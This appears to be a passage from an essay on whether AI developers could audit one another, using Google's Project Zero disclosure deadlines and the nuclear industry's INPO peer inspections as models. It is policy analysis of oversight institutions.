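In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to fix it in its regular monthly update, although Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, complained publicly that Google had put its deadline ahead of customers' safety. The following month Google introduced the 14-day extension, which would have covered this case. Microsoft's criticism evidently improved how Google audited it.

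In 2019, the team described how a few websites had been breaking into iPhones. Apple objected that the attack had targeted websites related to the Uyghur minority in China, and that Google had falsely led iPhone users in general to think they were at risk. Apple also disputed how long the attack had lasted. It did not deny the flaws, which it had already fixed. A software flaw can be proved by using it, so the companies argued about how much these flaws mattered.

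Google's own products are subject to the same deadline, and Google missed it once in the period the table covers. In 2022 the team also criticised phone makers, including Google, for leaving known flaws in a graphics chip open months after the chip's designer had fixed them. Google's average may be better because it updates its Chrome browser often and its engineers can talk in person to the people who found the flaw, rather than because the team favours its employer. Outsiders can't easily check whether the team looks as hard at Google's products as at Apple's, but the team would struggle to hide favouritism over deadlines because it publishes the dates.

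Competitors audit Google in return. In 2017 Microsoft's researchers found a serious flaw in Chrome, reported it privately, and then pointed out that Google had published the code for its fix before most users had received it.

### Whether AI developers could copy Project Zero

AI developers could adopt some of Project Zero's conditions. A developer could announce a fixed disclosure deadline in advance, apply it to its own models too, and publish every date. Competitors could then object to the rule, but they couldn't accuse the developer of timing a disclosure to hurt them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on their timing case by case, whereas such a rule would have bound them in advance.

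Access to a competitor's product is harder to get in AI than in software. Microsoft can't stop Google's researchers from studying a copy of Windows on their own computers. Most leading AI models run only on the developer's computers, and the developer can close a competitor's account. But outsiders can test models with public weights as freely as Google tests Windows.

AI models are also harder to repair completely than ordinary software. A programmer can usually remove a software flaw entirely, and anyone can confirm this by trying the old attack again. Retraining an AI model usually makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it. If an attack worked 10% of the time before the repair and 1% afterwards, the two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the developer had met the deadline. A deadline for AI would therefore need a target, such as a maximum success rate on new attacks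 of the same kind, set by somebody other than the two companies.

Project Zero is also some evidence in favor of internal review. Its researchers work for Google, and they publish flaws in Google's products on the same terms as flaws in other companies' products. A single AI project with no rivals could set up a similar team, but it couldn't compare its repair times with those of other developers. If its managers changed the disclosure deadline, no competitor would be there to accuse them of protecting themselves.

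### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 convinced the heads of American electricity companies that an accident at any reactor could ruin all of them. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every company that runs an American nuclear power station has joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

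About every two years, INPO sends a team to each station that includes experienced staff on loan from other companies. The team spends around two weeks watching people work, then grades the station from 1, the best, to 5. The report goes to the company's chief executive and stays confidential, but INPO tells the chief executives how each station has done when they meet once a year. An executive whose station got a poor grade has to face people whose businesses it endangers. The grade also affects the company's premiums at a mutual insurer that the operators own.

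Companies that compete for customers would find this difficult. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so a company in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Ohio how to run a reactor better, and an engineer on loan had no reason to exaggerate what she found.

Peer pressure was not always enough. Inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut it down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. In early 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Rees considers the regulator essential to the system because executives knew that if they ignored INPO, a body with legal power might step in.

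American reactors have since become much more reliable. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced by running constantly at full power, and by the early 2000s they produced about 90%. INPO was only partly responsible, because the regulator also became stricter and companies had growing financial reasons to avoid shutdowns. INPO's inspections also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant.

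Confidentiality helps operators be frank with inspectors, but it keeps the public from seeing the grades. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain INPO reports that the regulator held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against it, reasoning that companies might stop handing over such information voluntarily if the government published it.

### How much of this fits AI

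A catastrophe caused by one AI developer would probably bring strict rules and public anger on the rest. But developers compete hard for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from Anthropic to OpenAI would see designs worth billions of dollars. Independent evaluators could inspect the companies instead and report grades to a closed meeting of chief executives, which would keep the peer pressure without requiring companies to lend one another staff.

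The joint standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned in 2026 partly resembles INPO, but its founders wanted to do without government oversight. Peach Bottom suggests that this would be a mistake. An AI executive who ignored a bad grade would have less to fear than Peach Bottom's managers did, unless a regulator could stop the company from training or selling its models.

People who want safety without rivalry sometimes cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model, and it does show that companies can improve one another without competing for customers. But INPO depends on having many companies. Its yearly meeting works because each chief executive sits among others who run similar reactors, and a grade of 4 is shameful only when someone else has earned a 1. A single AI project could hire inspectors as good as INPO's, but it would have no peers to be compared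 with.

Foreign rivals might act as watchdogs for a national AI project. After the Chernobyl disaster, operators from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, and its members inspect each other's power stations across borders. Governments accept these inspections for reactors that make electricity, but they have never let foreign rivals inspect their weapons laboratories in the same way. A government that regarded AGI as a weapon would probably refuse such inspections too.
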